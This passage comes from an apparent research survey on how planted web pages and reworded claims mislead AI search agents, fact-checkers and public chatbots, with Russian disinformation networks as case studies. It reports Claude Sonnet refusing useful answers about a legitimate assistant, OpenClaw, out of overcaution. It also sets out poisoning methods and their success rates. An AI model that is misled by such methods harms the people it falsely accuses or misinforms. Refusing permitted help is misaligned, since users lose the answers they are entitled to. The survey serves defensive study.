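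Zhu and colleagues addressed fabricated agreement with a warning that asked for primary sources, or for independent ones that didn't seem to repeat the same unsupported claim. In DeerFlow, the warning lowered the endorsement rate from 60–76%, depending on the model, to 37–57%. When a second agent checked the finished report claim by claim, the rates were 20–58%. Combining the two measures worked best for two of the models, but worse than either alone for the third. The second agent searched the same poisoned material, so it could find the planted documents again and take them as confirmation.

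The models failed in these ways even though they could recognise the documents as false. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with search access all judged it misleading when asked to check it, and three of those five were the models that later ran the research agents. Kawada and Kellis found the same gap between checking and answering when they tested models on logic puzzles. The resident may therefore get a better answer by asking the chatbot to investigate the three websites than by asking it whether the councillor took a bribe. Nobody has tested this for accusations, and the checkers in Zhu and colleagues' study had the advantage of looking for errors that authoritative records could expose.

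### How the most resistant models resisted

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini were the hardest models to fool in SearchGEO, apparently for different reasons. Sonnet often pointed out that the planted pages might be coordinated, then answered from the remaining results. GPT-5.4-mini searched only 1.4 times per question on average, and Chen and colleagues suggest that it relied on what it had learned in training. Either approach works for diabetes supplements, because honest pages and training data on them are plentiful, but a model checking the rumour about the councillor may have neither.

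An additional experiment tested a less familiar subject, the add-ons, called skills, that users can install in the open-source AI assistant OpenClaw. The researchers wrote ten questions about which skill to install for a high-stakes task, such as handling payroll, and planted three separate-looking sources that recommended an invented one. Sonnet rejected the invented skill all ten times, while GPT-5.4-mini accepted it every time and supplied the installation command. In the main test, GPT-5.4-mini had recommended an invented brand in only 2 of 264 attacks. In a matched test across three families of assistants, it accepted 17 of 18 invented skills, and the larger GPT-5.5 accepted 16.

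A likely explanation is that these assistants were too new for the models to know much about them from training, though the researchers didn't test this. If that explanation is right, a low attack success rate on well-known subjects is weak evidence of how a model would treat an accusation against somebody obscure.

Sonnet's caution also kept it from giving a useful answer to any of the same ten OpenClaw questions when the researchers asked them without planted pages. In eight cases it denied that OpenClaw, or a way of using a skill with it, was legitimate, though both were real. GPT-5.4-mini did not make this mistake. Sonnet made no false rejections in three questions about another assistant, Hermes Agent, or in eight about ordinary developer tools, so it wasn't rejecting everything unfamiliar. It also stopped denying OpenClaw's legitimacy when the researchers changed four of the tasks so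 that the skill would only read information instead of acting on it, but it still gave no useful answer in three of the four.

Sonnet therefore seems to become stricter when a mistake could do more harm. That would protect an innocent councillor, but it could also lead a model to dismiss a true report of bribery from a little-known local blog.

Sonnet had a perfect record in SearchGEO but failed in an example from HAE-GEO. A user asked whether to choose children's shoes from Nanga or from one of two brands that Bi and colleagues had invented. Sonnet replied that it had found reliable information only on the invented brands and couldn't verify anything about Nanga. It relied on two fake comparisons that appeared independent. Sonnet 4.6 had written the benchmark's planted pages, so it accepted text from the same model. The researchers chose this example to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't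 show how often Sonnet fails. But it closely resembles the councillor's problem, because the planted pages were the only ones that seemed to answer the question.

Anthropic, Google and several of the other developers have released newer models since these tests, so the rankings are out of date. The OpenClaw results suggest that even a current ranking would depend heavily on the subject of the questions.

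### Claims that are hard to check

Success rates in SearchGEO also varied by subject, with three planted sources that looked separate succeeding in 8% of health cases, 11% of finance cases, 39% of software cases and 42% of legal cases. The legal questions were about how to do something, such as deal with a problem at work, and the planted pages promoted an invented service. Developers may have trained their models to be particularly careful about health and finance. If they have done the same for alleged crimes, a planted accusation might succeed less often than the averages suggest.

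Other evidence points the opposite way. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 34 studies of attacks and defences. One of them, SafeSearch, added a single unreliable website to real search results and found attack success rates of up to 90.5%. Misinformation that was hard to verify was the most dangerous. A secret payment is harder to verify than almost any of the false claims in these benchmarks, which concern products and findings that should have left public records.

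Follow-up searches also helped more in SearchGEO than they would help the resident's chatbot, because an agent that moved away from the original question got only honest results. According to Luo and colleagues, the study *Breadcrumbing* found that agents often dilute the influence of a single planted page by searching further, but that attacks succeed much more often when every search returns another planted entry. If the councillor's enemy publishes separate pages about the payment, the planning vote and the builder, his sites could appear in each of the chatbot's searches.

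An attacker may not need to state the false conclusion. Luo and colleagues tested an attack in which planted pages introduce an invented measure for comparing products, which the agent then uses in its research. The attacker's product became the top choice in 16% to 28% of reports, while the same number of ordinary promotional pages or pages with hidden instructions had almost no effect. Instructions to verify claims reduced the success rate but also made the reports noticeably less useful. In the same way, someone could invent a "hidden interests score" for councillors and let the agent work out that one of them scores badly. An agent that checked every sentence about her might then find nothing false.

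None of the 34 studies carried out such an attack from start to finish on a commercial product. Zhu and colleagues came close with Gemini Deep Research, but they supplied the documents themselves. Thomas Germain and CCTV fooled public chatbots through the live web, but ran too few trials to calculate a success rate. The percentages from SearchGEO and HAE-GEO describe models in researchers' own test systems. A public chatbot may have a better search engine and additional filters, or it may run on a cheaper model that is easier to fool.

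## Poisoning attacks on systems built to check facts

Most of the search agents described so far wrote recommendations or research reports. A system built to check facts might be better protected because it splits the claim into parts, looks for evidence on each part, can answer "not enough information" and has to give reasons for its verdict. These features help against crude attacks, but much less against an attacker who plans for them.

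### Adding false evidence and hiding true evidence

*Fact-Saboteurs* (Abdelnabi and Fritz, 2022) distinguishes planting, which adds misleading evidence, from camouflaging, which alters genuine evidence so that the checker can't find or use it. One form of camouflaging rewrites a sentence to leave out the relevant fact. Another replaces letters with lookalike characters that a person wouldn't notice but a program can't read properly.

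They tested both on systems that pick the five Wikipedia sentences most relevant to a claim and label the claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info". The claims came from FEVER, a set of more than 185,000 that people wrote from Wikipedia articles. The fact-checking systems were much simpler than today's chatbots, so the pattern in the results matters more than the exact figures.

Before any attack, the main system labelled 71% of false claims correctly. Planted sentences cut this to 51% when the genuine evidence was still available, and to 49% when they replaced it. Lookalike characters cut accuracy to 50% when the altered sentences replaced the originals, but it stayed at 71% when the originals were still available.

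Camouflage works only for someone who can edit the page that contains the truth. The councillor's enemy can't edit the town's minutes, but he can plant new pages. Abdelnabi and Fritz advise checkers to use diverse and independent sources, so that a single campaign is less likely to manipulate them all. This protects well against camouflage, but it works against planting only if the checker can tell which sources are independent.

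Planting evidence worked much better for making false claims look true than for making true claims look false. One reason is that discrediting a true claim requires evidence for something that contradicts it, which was harder to generate. When Abdelnabi and Fritz prompted their text generator to support a negative statement, it sometimes ignored the "not" and produced evidence for the original claim. Swapping in a different name didn't always produce a contradiction either, because both versions could be true.

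The other reason seems to be how the systems weighed evidence. One true claim was that Fox 2000 Pictures had released the film *Soul Food*. The researchers planted three sentences naming Columbia Pictures instead, and the system retrieved five sentences, including all three planted ones. It still answered "supported", and its confidence fell only from 96% to 86%. Abdelnabi and Fritz suspect that such systems look for any sentence that agrees with the claim and neglect those that contradict it, perhaps because their training never included conflicting evidence.

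This would help an accuser, who needs only one page that agrees with him, while the councillor's denial would have little effect. It isn't clear whether current language models have the same weakness. The later studies of planted evidence attacked both true and false claims, but their main results combine the two.

### Splitting the claim into questions

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FACT2FICTION*, attacked two fact-checkers that use language models. InFact, from Rothermel and colleagues, writes up to ten questions about a claim, while DEFAME decides what to search for next after seeing earlier results. For comparison, they also attacked a simple system that searches for the claim as a whole. All three ran on GPT-4o-mini and searched a fixed collection of web text for each claim in AVeriTeC. The researchers used only claims that a system had correctly labelled "supported" or "refuted",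 about 270 for each system, and counted an attack as successful if it produced the opposite verdict.

Splitting the claim did make the systems less vulnerable to PoisonedRAG, an older attack that writes passages about the claim as a whole. When there were 8 planted passages for every 100 genuine ones, this attack reversed 57% of the simple system's verdicts, but only 42% of DEFAME's and 45% of InFact's. One claim was that Sean Connery had refused in a letter to appear in an Apple commercial. A planted passage might say that his friends confirm the letter, but this doesn't answer the question of who first published the story. Genuine pages identify the source as Scoopertino, a satirical website about Apple, and that one answer can be enough to reject the claim.

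Fact2Fiction, an attack by He and colleagues, also splits the claim. It predicts the checker's questions, chooses false answers that are consistent with each other, and writes passages to support each answer. The checker retrieves only the five closest passages for each search, so a few planted passages that match the question well can crowd out the genuine evidence.

| Planted passages, relative to genuine ones | DEFAME verdicts reversed | InFact verdicts reversed | Simple system's verdicts reversed |
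|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42.4% | 46.0% | 43.4% |
| 2% | 52.0% | 54.5% | 53.2% |
| 4% | 58.4% | 56.6% | 66.0% |
| 8% | 63.6% | 59.9% | 65.7% |

Splitting the claim gave no clear protection when the attacker planted the fewest passages. Even when splitting helped, the attack still reversed more than half of the verdicts.

The percentages in the first column understate the attacker's share of what the checkers read. Each claim had about 823 genuine passages on average, so 1% means about eight planted ones, yet those eight made up 65% of what DEFAME retrieved. The attack can also work when planted passages are a minority of those retrieved. At the 1% level, they made up only 25% of what InFact retrieved, but 46% of its verdicts were reversed.

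*Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (2026) points out that planted evidence also has to mislead the model that gives the verdict. Against DEFAME at the 1% level, the older attack supplied 66% of the retrieved text, about the same share as Fact2Fiction, but it reversed fewer verdicts (34%) because of the content of its passages.

Some attacks that didn't reverse the verdict still produced a wrong one. With these included, Fact2Fiction caused errors on 56% of DEFAME's claims and 65% of InFact's at the 1% level. An accuser might be satisfied with an error that doesn't reverse the verdict. If a chatbot's answer to residents changes from "the bribery story is false" to "the evidence conflicts", the councillor is worse off.

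### What published reasons give away

Fact2Fiction begins by submitting the claim to the checker and reading its justification. In one example, the checker had rejected the claim that a New Zealand food bill banned gardening, on the grounds that the bill affirmed people's right to grow food for personal use. The attacker then planned a false answer that directly contradicted this reason by claiming that strict registration rules limited personal gardening.

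The justification also shows which questions decided the verdict, and this helped the attack more than using the justification to choose the false answers. When He and colleagues spread the planted passages evenly over all the questions, the success rate at the 1% level fell from 42% to 35% on DEFAME and from 46% to 34% on InFact. These lower rates are about the same as the older attack's. When they instead ignored the justification while choosing the false answers, success fell by less than three percentage points on either system. At the 8% level, spreading the passages evenly lowered success by only three or four points, because the attacker had enough passages for every question.

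He and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between transparency and security. A checker that kept its reasons secret would be harder to attack with a few pages, but its users couldn't check its reasoning. They didn't test an attack that didn't use the justification, so the full benefit of secrecy could be larger than they measured.

Hiding the chatbot's reasons and links would probably do little to protect someone from a simple accusation. The councillor's enemy can tell without them that the main question is whether the builder paid her. He could still learn something from the reasons, because if the chatbot replied that it had found no police investigation, he would know what to invent next. But the resident needs the reasons and links more than he does, because without them nobody could notice that the whole case rests on three unfamiliar websites.

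### A few passages against genuine evidence

In *ADMIT*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether genuine evidence protects a checker that also reads planted passages. Their attacker knows the claim and can add short passages to the collection, but knows nothing about the search tool or the model. The attacker therefore builds a substitute by gathering web text similar to what the checker might read and asking another language model for a verdict, then revises the false passage until that verdict changes.

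Writing a false passage that works takes little effort. In a test with 100 claims, 41 of the first drafts changed the substitute's verdict, and 65 claims had a successful passage within five attempts, at an average cost of 1.3 cents each. Eight of the nine models that Wu and colleagues asked to write false passages never refused. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused between 6.5% and 23% of the time, depending on the subject. Models might refuse more often if asked to accuse a named person of a crime, but the researchers didn't test this.

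The paper reports that attacks succeeded 86% of the time on average, with planted text making up less than one millionth of the collection. As in Fact2Fiction, an attack counted as a success only if it reversed the verdict. The 86% rate matches the runs in which the attacker planted five passages and the model read only five, so almost nothing it read was genuine. The GPT-4o results cover runs in which original passages remained.

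| Subject of the claims | 1 planted, 9 original | 5 planted, 5 original | 4 planted, 1 original | 5 planted, almost no original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 44% | 63% | 63% | 81% |
| Health | 21% | 59% | 73% | 78% |
| Science | 48% | 82% | 56% | 95% |
| Climate | 40% | 67% | 73% | 81% |

Genuine evidence weakened the attack but did not stop it. On the science claims, a single original passage lowered its success rate from 95% to 56%, yet one planted passage among nine original ones still reversed 21% to 48% of verdicts. Adding more original passages didn't always help on the science claims, perhaps because the extra ones were less relevant.

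The attack succeeded more often on unsettled claims than on well-established ones. On general-knowledge claims, it succeeded 52% of the time when the model's own knowledge, the retrieved evidence and the correct label all agreed, and 98% of the time when the model could not reach a verdict, with or without search. One such unsettled claim was that Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, graduated tenth in his class.

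A rumour about a bribe in a small town is unsettled in the same way, so the right answer is "not enough information". This result suggests that claims that should get that answer are also the easiest to manipulate. A model might be more careful about a crime than about a general's class rank, but Wu and colleagues didn't test this.

Wu and colleagues found that the attack also worked on agents that check claims in steps, alternating between searching, reading and reflecting. Depending on the subject, one planted passage per claim reversed 37% to 65% of the agents' verdicts, and five reversed 88% to 94%. They tended to settle on a definite answer even when the evidence conflicted.

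When the model judged each passage separately and took the majority verdict, the attack's success rate on general knowledge rose from 63% to 93%. This is probably because many original passages don't settle the claim by themselves, while every planted passage does. In the councillor's case, genuine pages about her voting record wouldn't mention a bribe, so they wouldn't count as votes against the three planted pages that allege one.

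Requiring the model to justify its verdict did not protect it either. Wu and colleagues report that in every successful attack, the model's reasons supported the false verdict and showed no sign of manipulation, although elsewhere they describe answers that contained some hedging.

The successful passages often distorted a known fact instead of denying it. To support the false claim that Amsterdam isn't the capital of the Netherlands, a flat denial failed, but a passage that accepted Amsterdam's constitutional status and called The Hague the "de facto capital" succeeded. The councillor's enemy also has a fact to distort, because the councillor did vote for the builder's scheme.

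### Rewording the claim

A fact-checker can fail even if nobody has planted anything. In *DECEIVE-AFC*, Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed only the wording of claims and let three fact-checking systems search the open web as usual. They used 1,642 claims, about half of them true. The table compares their rewordings with the most damaging of several simpler tricks, such as replacing letters with numbers or lookalike characters.

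| System | Accuracy on original claims | With the most damaging simple trick | With reworded claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEFAME | 78.7% | 70.6% | 53.7% |
| HiSS | 77.5% | 69.1% | 61.9% |
| LEMMA | 66.1% | 55.2% | 51.1% |

Guessing would be right about half the time, so the rewordings left DEFAME and LEMMA little better than chance.

The systems failed because the claim's wording affects every later stage of the check. Rare synonyms, unusual names and unnecessary background lead to worse search queries, so the system retrieves weaker evidence. Double negatives and irrelevant but true statements make it harder for the model to connect the evidence to the main point. Indirect references add steps. If a rumour accuses "the member who seconded the motion on the housing scheme" over a payment, the checker must identify the councillor before it can look for the payment, and a mistake at either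 step ruins the check.

Rewording a claim probably also makes existing fact-checks harder to find. Ou and colleagues developed their rewordings on a version of GPT-4o with web search, which correctly judged 90.5% of the original claims and 57.4% of the reworded ones. They attribute the high accuracy on the original claims to the model finding published fact-checks that contained the same claim and its verdict. They didn't measure whether rewording made these articles harder to find.

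Some of the apparent errors may have been reasonable answers to a slightly different claim. While developing a rewording, the researchers required the old and new versions to imply each other, but in the final evaluation they required only that the two didn't contradict each other, and had people check the doubtful cases. A rewording that made a claim conditional or speculative could pass this looser test without meaning quite the same thing. Even so, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues also found that rewriting claims with persuasion techniques substantially worsened both retrieval and verdicts (*LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, 2026).

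Rewording a false accusation is less likely to get it confirmed if no page supports it. Ou and colleagues left out claims whose correct label was "not enough information", so their results don't show how often rewording would get an unproven bribe labelled as supported. Rewording could be more dangerous when combined with planted pages, for example if the wording includes a coined name such as "the Harcourt memo". But the councillor's enemy controls the wording only if residents paste his text into the chatbot, so this part of the attack fails if they ask in their own words.

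### From test collections to the live web

The studies gave their attackers quite different powers.

| Study | Where the system searched | What the attacker used | What the attacker changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdelnabi and Fritz | A fixed copy of Wikipedia | The claim and data for training similar systems | One or more sentences per claim |
| He and colleagues | A fixed collection for each claim | The claim and the checker's verdict and reasons | Passages equal to 1% to 8% of the genuine ones in the main tests |
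| Wu and colleagues | Fixed collections of about 5,000 to 5.4 million passages | The claim and a substitute checker | One to five passages per claim |
| Ou and colleagues | The open web | The claim and a substitute checker | Only the claim's wording |

The high success rates for planted passages depend on the search tool finding those passages. It usually did in the fixed collections, and in ADMIT it found nearly all of them. A commercial search engine may return planted pages less often, which would lower these rates on the live web.

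A data void, where few genuine sources discuss a claim, helps an attacker. AVeriTeC supplies hundreds of genuine passages for each claim, but the councillor's enemy would compete with far fewer. That situation is closer to the ADMIT runs in which the model saw almost no original passages than to those in which it saw nine.

The web also gives a checker information that these tests mostly left out. ADMIT can attribute its false passages to Reuters or the World Health Organization, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the effect of publisher names and dates. On the live web, a checker can see that a supposed Reuters report isn't on Reuters' website. This would expose a report falsely attributed to a known outlet, but not an invented local paper with its own domain.

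Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GPE*, built a benchmark that comes closer to these conditions. It includes claims about politics and celebrity gossip, varies the proportion of poisoned documents for the same claim, and records each document's address, publisher and date. It also links documents to their publishers so researchers can study how often claims rely on the same source. But it identifies publishers by name and domain, so three sites with different names and one hidden owner would count as three publishers.

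## How public chatbots handle real networks of false sites

In most of the tests described so far, researchers planted the false pages themselves. Propagandists also plant false stories on the live web, and journalists and academics have asked public chatbots about them. The best-documented operations are Russian. Many of their stories accuse named people of theft or corruption, so they are closer to the councillor's case than claims about invented sunscreen brands are. But most of the accused are national politicians, who get plenty of honest news coverage.

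### Three overlapping operations

John Mark Dougan, a former deputy sheriff from Florida, fled to Moscow after an investigation into computer hacking and extortion. Sadeghi (2024) reports in *Top 10 Generative AI Models Mimic Russian Disinformation Claims* that by June 2024 Dougan's network had 167 websites posing as local news outlets. Some, such as the Houston Post, reused the names of defunct newspapers. Sadeghi works for NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites and sells the ratings.

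The network's stories usually start with a video on a YouTube account with few followers, in which someone claiming to be a journalist or whistleblower presents forged documents. Dozens of obscure pro-Kremlin sites then report the video, and the story eventually reaches Russian government sites and mainstream media. One story claimed that the mother-in-law of Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky had bought a $5 million mansion in Egypt, and that the journalist who exposed the purchase had been murdered. Egyptian officials found no record of any such journalist.

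Storm-1516 is researchers' name for a Russian operation that often publishes false stories on fabricated sites and imitations of real ones. According to Alliance4Europe, pro-Russian influencers, anonymous "news" accounts and parody accounts spread the stories first. Storm-1516 isn't clearly separate from Dougan's network. Sadeghi attributed a set of false stories to Dougan in 2024 and the same set to Storm-1516 in *AI and Data Voids* (2025). Many of these stories accuse Ukrainian officials of spending Western aid on villas, yachts and sports cars.

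Since April 2022, the Pravda network has republished material from Russian state media, officials and influencers on about 150 sites in dozens of languages. It writes nothing itself, so its copies add no evidence to the originals. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) cites an estimate that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Hardly anyone reads the sites, and one of the English-language ones averaged 955 visitors a month. The French agency Viginum traced the network to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

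A false story about Maia Sandu, the president of Moldova, shows how quickly these operations can spread an accusation. *O amplă campanie de dezinformare fără scrupule o țintește pe Maia Sandu* (Rusu, 2025) traces the story to a clone of an American magazine's website, which published it on 30 July 2025 and edited it within two and a half hours. By 4 August, more than 25 Telegram and X accounts had spread it in several languages, with help from media sites that Rusu links to the Pravda network and to Doppelganger, another Russian campaign.

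Some of the sites also cite official-sounding bodies. One fake news site accused Sandu of running a child-trafficking scheme. Its main source was a report by the Russian Foundation to Battle Injustice, which the EU has sanctioned (Newsday carried the story). This resembles the citation chains in SearchGEO. In Sadeghi's 2024 test, one chatbot accepted another of the foundation's reports, about an invented forced-fertilisation programme in Ukraine, and described it as a months-long investigation that had verified the programme existed.

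### The insult attributed to Igor Grosu

In 2025, before Moldova's parliamentary election, a story spread that the speaker of its parliament, Igor Grosu, had compared Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". According to NewsGuard's findings, reported by Euronews (2025), the story came from a fabricated news report that imitated the Romanian outlet Digi24 and used AI-generated audio of Grosu's voice.

The technology news site The Decoder attributes the claim to Storm-1516 but also writes that it originated with the Pravda network. The second attribution is probably wrong, because Pravda sites only republish material. They may well have helped spread the claim, since the network includes a site that Recorded Future (2025) describes as an aggregator focused on Moldovan politics.

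In August 2025, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots whether Grosu had made the remark. Six repeated the claim as fact: Mistral's Le Chat, Claude, Pi, Copilot, Meta AI and Perplexity. Claude did so despite having the lowest error rate of the ten in that month's audit, at 10%.

The press reports don't show which pages each chatbot read on this question, but The Decoder reported that Copilot had been citing the Pravda network's posts on the Russian social media platform VK. A speaker who insulted the whole country would have made headlines in Moldova, so the lack of a genuine report was good evidence against the story. The same was true of the remark attributed to Amy Coney Barrett.

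NewsGuard's other work on Moldova offers little evidence that chatbots are more careful about alleged crimes than about insults. *New Kremlin-Linked Influence Campaign Targeting Moldovan Elections Draws 17 Million Views* (Maitland, Lee and Roache, 2025) describes a Storm-1516 campaign that accused Moldova's government of corruption. When asked about the campaign's claims, the leading chatbots answered inaccurately more than a third of the time, about the same rate as for false news in general.

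### What the audits asked

Sadeghi's 2024 audit covered 19 false stories from Dougan's network. She put each one to ten chatbots as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumed the story was true, and as a request to help spread it. In the 570 answers, the chatbots repeated the story outright 152 times, repeated it with a caveat 29 times, debunked it 245 times and avoided the question 144 times. The headline figure of 32% combines the first two groups.

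A third of the prompts were written as if by a propagandist. One of them told the chatbot to write an article about an invented whistleblower for a site called the San Francisco Chronicle, and eight of the ten chatbots did. This shows that chatbots will help a liar, but it doesn't show what they would tell a resident who asks an honest question. Sadeghi doesn't give separate rates for the three kinds of prompt.

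Some failures followed neutral questions. Several chatbots repeated a story that a Secret Service agent had supposedly found a wiretap at Donald Trump's Florida home, and cited the fake Flagstaff Post and Houston Post. Another wrote that the fake site ChicagoChron.com had "a reputation for accuracy". Like the models that Schuster and colleagues tested, these chatbots seem to have treated the sites as reliable because their names sounded like newspapers.

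Nearly all the chatbots refuted the story that Zelensky had bought two superyachts with Western aid, and cited fact checks. But several repeated the story about his mother-in-law's mansion, citing a site that the *New York Times* and others had already exposed as part of a Russian operation. A chatbot can apparently miss a warning about a site even when major newspapers have published it.

NewsGuard's March 2025 audit used the same three kinds of prompt to test chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.55% of 450 answers, debunked them in 48.22% and gave no real answer in 18.22%. Eight of the chatbots cite sources, and seven of those linked to Pravda articles. Such links appeared in 56 answers, including some that debunked the claim.

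NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten chatbots repeated false claims about the news in 35% of answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. The share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero over the same period. NewsGuard attributes both changes to web search, which let the chatbots answer questions about recent events but also exposed them to unreliable pages.

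The share of correct debunks must also have risen, from 51% to 65%, because the three shares add up to 100%. In monthly reports such as *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), NewsGuard calculates a "fail rate" that counts non-answers as failures. By that measure, the chatbots improved over the year, from 49% to 35%. Among only the questions they answered, the share of false answers rose from 26% to 35%, well short of doubling.

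The right measure depends on the claim. NewsGuard uses claims that it can prove false, so a chatbot that says it can't judge one has missed a provable falsehood. For an unproven rumour about a councillor, "I can't confirm this" would be the right answer. A chatbot that never declines to answer could therefore be more useful for news but more dangerous for accusations. This is an inference, since the audit didn't include claims that nobody could settle.

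In August 2026, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reported the most recent of these audits, which is also the most favourable to chatbots. The American broadcaster ran it with NewsGuard, and they wrote 30 questions in English about false narratives that China, Iran or Russia had spread and that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. On average, the chatbots debunked these narratives about three-quarters of the time.

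At least one question assumed that the false story was true. After Russia shelled a historic monastery in Ukraine, pro-Kremlin accounts blamed Ukraine, so the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed it. Every chatbot corrected the premise. On another question, about a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT noted that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. Checking where a claim comes from in this way would help the councillor, although Chinese state media are much easier to recognise than three websites with a hidden owner.

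NPR also compared the chatbots with search engines. A chatbot failed if it didn't challenge the false narrative at all, and a search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page gave only false information. The chatbots failed less often, even though a search engine could pass with just one accurate link. The chatbots cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as the search engines linked to such media, so they probably did better because they handled similar sources more critically.

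The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than either. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives, Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing showed summaries for fewer than half of the questions, so its result rests on a small sample. Google objected that the questions were "rare" and that many of the supposed failures gave useful context and links. A resident who types the rumour into a search engine may read one of these summaries without opening a chatbot, so the choice of product could matter as much as the evidence on the web.

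### Why the audits don't show a trend

The audits differ too much for their figures (32% in 2024, 35% in 2025 and about 25% in 2026) to establish a trend.

| Audit | False claims | Prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi, June 2024 | 19 from Dougan's network | Neutral, leading and malicious | 32% repeated, 25% no answer, 43% debunked |
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 spread by the Pravda network | Neutral, leading and malicious | 34% repeated, 18% no answer, 48% debunked |
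| NewsGuard, August 2025 | Topics in the news | Questions about news topics | 35% repeated, 0% no answer, 65% debunked |
| NPR, August 2026 | 30 spread by China, Iran or Russia | One question per narrative | About 75% debunked |

The first two audits used only stories from particular networks, and a third of their prompts asked for help spreading those stories. By the NPR figure, about a quarter of answers weren't debunks, but some of these still raised doubt, so they can't be equated with the answers that repeated a claim in earlier years.

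Results also vary from month to month within NewsGuard's own series. Its fail rate for 11 chatbots was 40% in June 2025 and 25% in July. In August it was 35% for ten chatbots, none of which declined a question. NewsGuard changes the claims every month, and some are harder than others. NewsGuard (2025) blames June's failures on fast-moving events such as the war between Israel and Iran, when false claims spread before accurate reporting was available.

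Companies also respond to the tests. After NPR shared the failed questions with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them, and Google said that some of its answers had already changed. Repeating the same questions would therefore produce better scores, even if the products handled new false stories no better. Auditors would never test an accusation against an obscure councillor, so no audit would prompt a company to correct it.

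### Deliberate grooming or a lack of other sources

Researchers disagree about why chatbots repeat stories from these networks. One explanation is LLM grooming, a term from the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit. In *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, its researchers argued that the Pravda network publishes in bulk with the "potential intent" of getting chatbots to reproduce propaganda. The network's tiny readership fits this explanation, because publishing so many articles for so few readers makes little sense as ordinary propaganda. Dougan also stated the aim openly in January 2025, when he told a meeting in Moscow that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

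An attempt to groom LLMs isn't evidence that the grooming worked, though. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested whether data voids are a better explanation than grooming. On 22 April 2025 they asked ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 13 questions each, repeating every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, for a total of 416 answers.

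Five of the questions came from NewsGuard's March audit. Three covered familiar claims that major outlets had debunked, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. The other five matched details found only in Pravda stories, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 laboratories developing biological weapons in Armenia. The researchers reasoned that Pravda links should turn up for all kinds of questions if grooming had worked, but should be concentrated on the obscure ones if data voids were the cause.

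Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. The links followed the pattern the researchers expected from data voids.

| Type of question | Answers | Answers with a Pravda link |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar claims | 96 | 0 |
| From NewsGuard's audit | 160 | 14 |
| Details found only in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |

Copilot produced 28 of the 34 answers with links, while ChatGPT and Gemini produced none. This conflicts with The Decoder's statement that Copilot stopped quoting Pravda directly in March 2025.

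Only four of the 34 answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Most of the others treated the claim as unverified or as disinformation, but about a third of them presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one identified the Pravda site itself as a source of disinformation.

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the problem is mostly a shortage of good information rather than manipulation. They criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full set of prompts, using prompts designed to get around safety filters, and counting as misinformation answers that repeated a claim with a warning. The wording of the questions probably explains part of the gap between 5% and 33%. NewsGuard asked why Zelensky had banned Trump's social network Truth Social, although he had not, and six of ten chatbots gave reasons for the supposed ban. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had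 banned it and requested a yes or no.

Their test is better at showing where Pravda links appear than why the pages are there. A data void filled on purpose looks the same to a chatbot as one filled by accident. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target data voids, but they doubt that Pravda does, because it republishes pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the subject. That argument is reasonable for Pravda, but it would not apply to the councillor's enemy, who writes three pages about a subject nobody else covers.

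The links also can't show whether a model learned a story in training, since a chatbot that repeats something from training has no page to cite. Of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, at least 17 didn't rely on a Pravda link. The false claims in those answers may have come from other websites or from training, or the chatbots may have made them up. Alyukov and colleagues think the chatbots probably didn't make them up, because several gave the same false answers, but they didn't rule it out.

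Sadeghi's essay on data voids, published four months before the study, addresses the same argument. She agrees that chatbots do well on events that many outlets have covered and badly on obscure ones, but argues that propagandists deliberately create and exploit the gaps in coverage. Her best example is a Russian state media report that Jepp Hansen, a Danish F-16 instructor, had died in a missile strike on Ukraine. Denmark's military denied having an F-16 instructor of that name. Almost nothing else on the web mentioned a Jepp Hansen, and several chatbots reported his death as fact.

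Both sides expect failures mostly on obscure subjects, and they disagree mainly about how much of that obscurity an adversary exploits on purpose. Sadeghi also reports that some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda by May 2025 but still repeated Russian falsehoods from other propaganda sites. This suggests the network's millions of articles weren't essential to the result.

NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the dispute. It sells its ratings, and Sadeghi's essay promotes FAILSafe, a NewsGuard product that supplies AI companies with debunked claims and lists of propaganda sites. NewsGuard audits Microsoft's Copilot, and Microsoft is a customer. Independent checks of NewsGuard's figures would therefore be useful. Alyukov and colleagues published their prompts and data, which makes their own study easier to check. But NewsGuard also helped run the NPR test, in which the chatbots did well,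 so its involvement doesn't guarantee an alarming result.

### Sources for sceptics and believers

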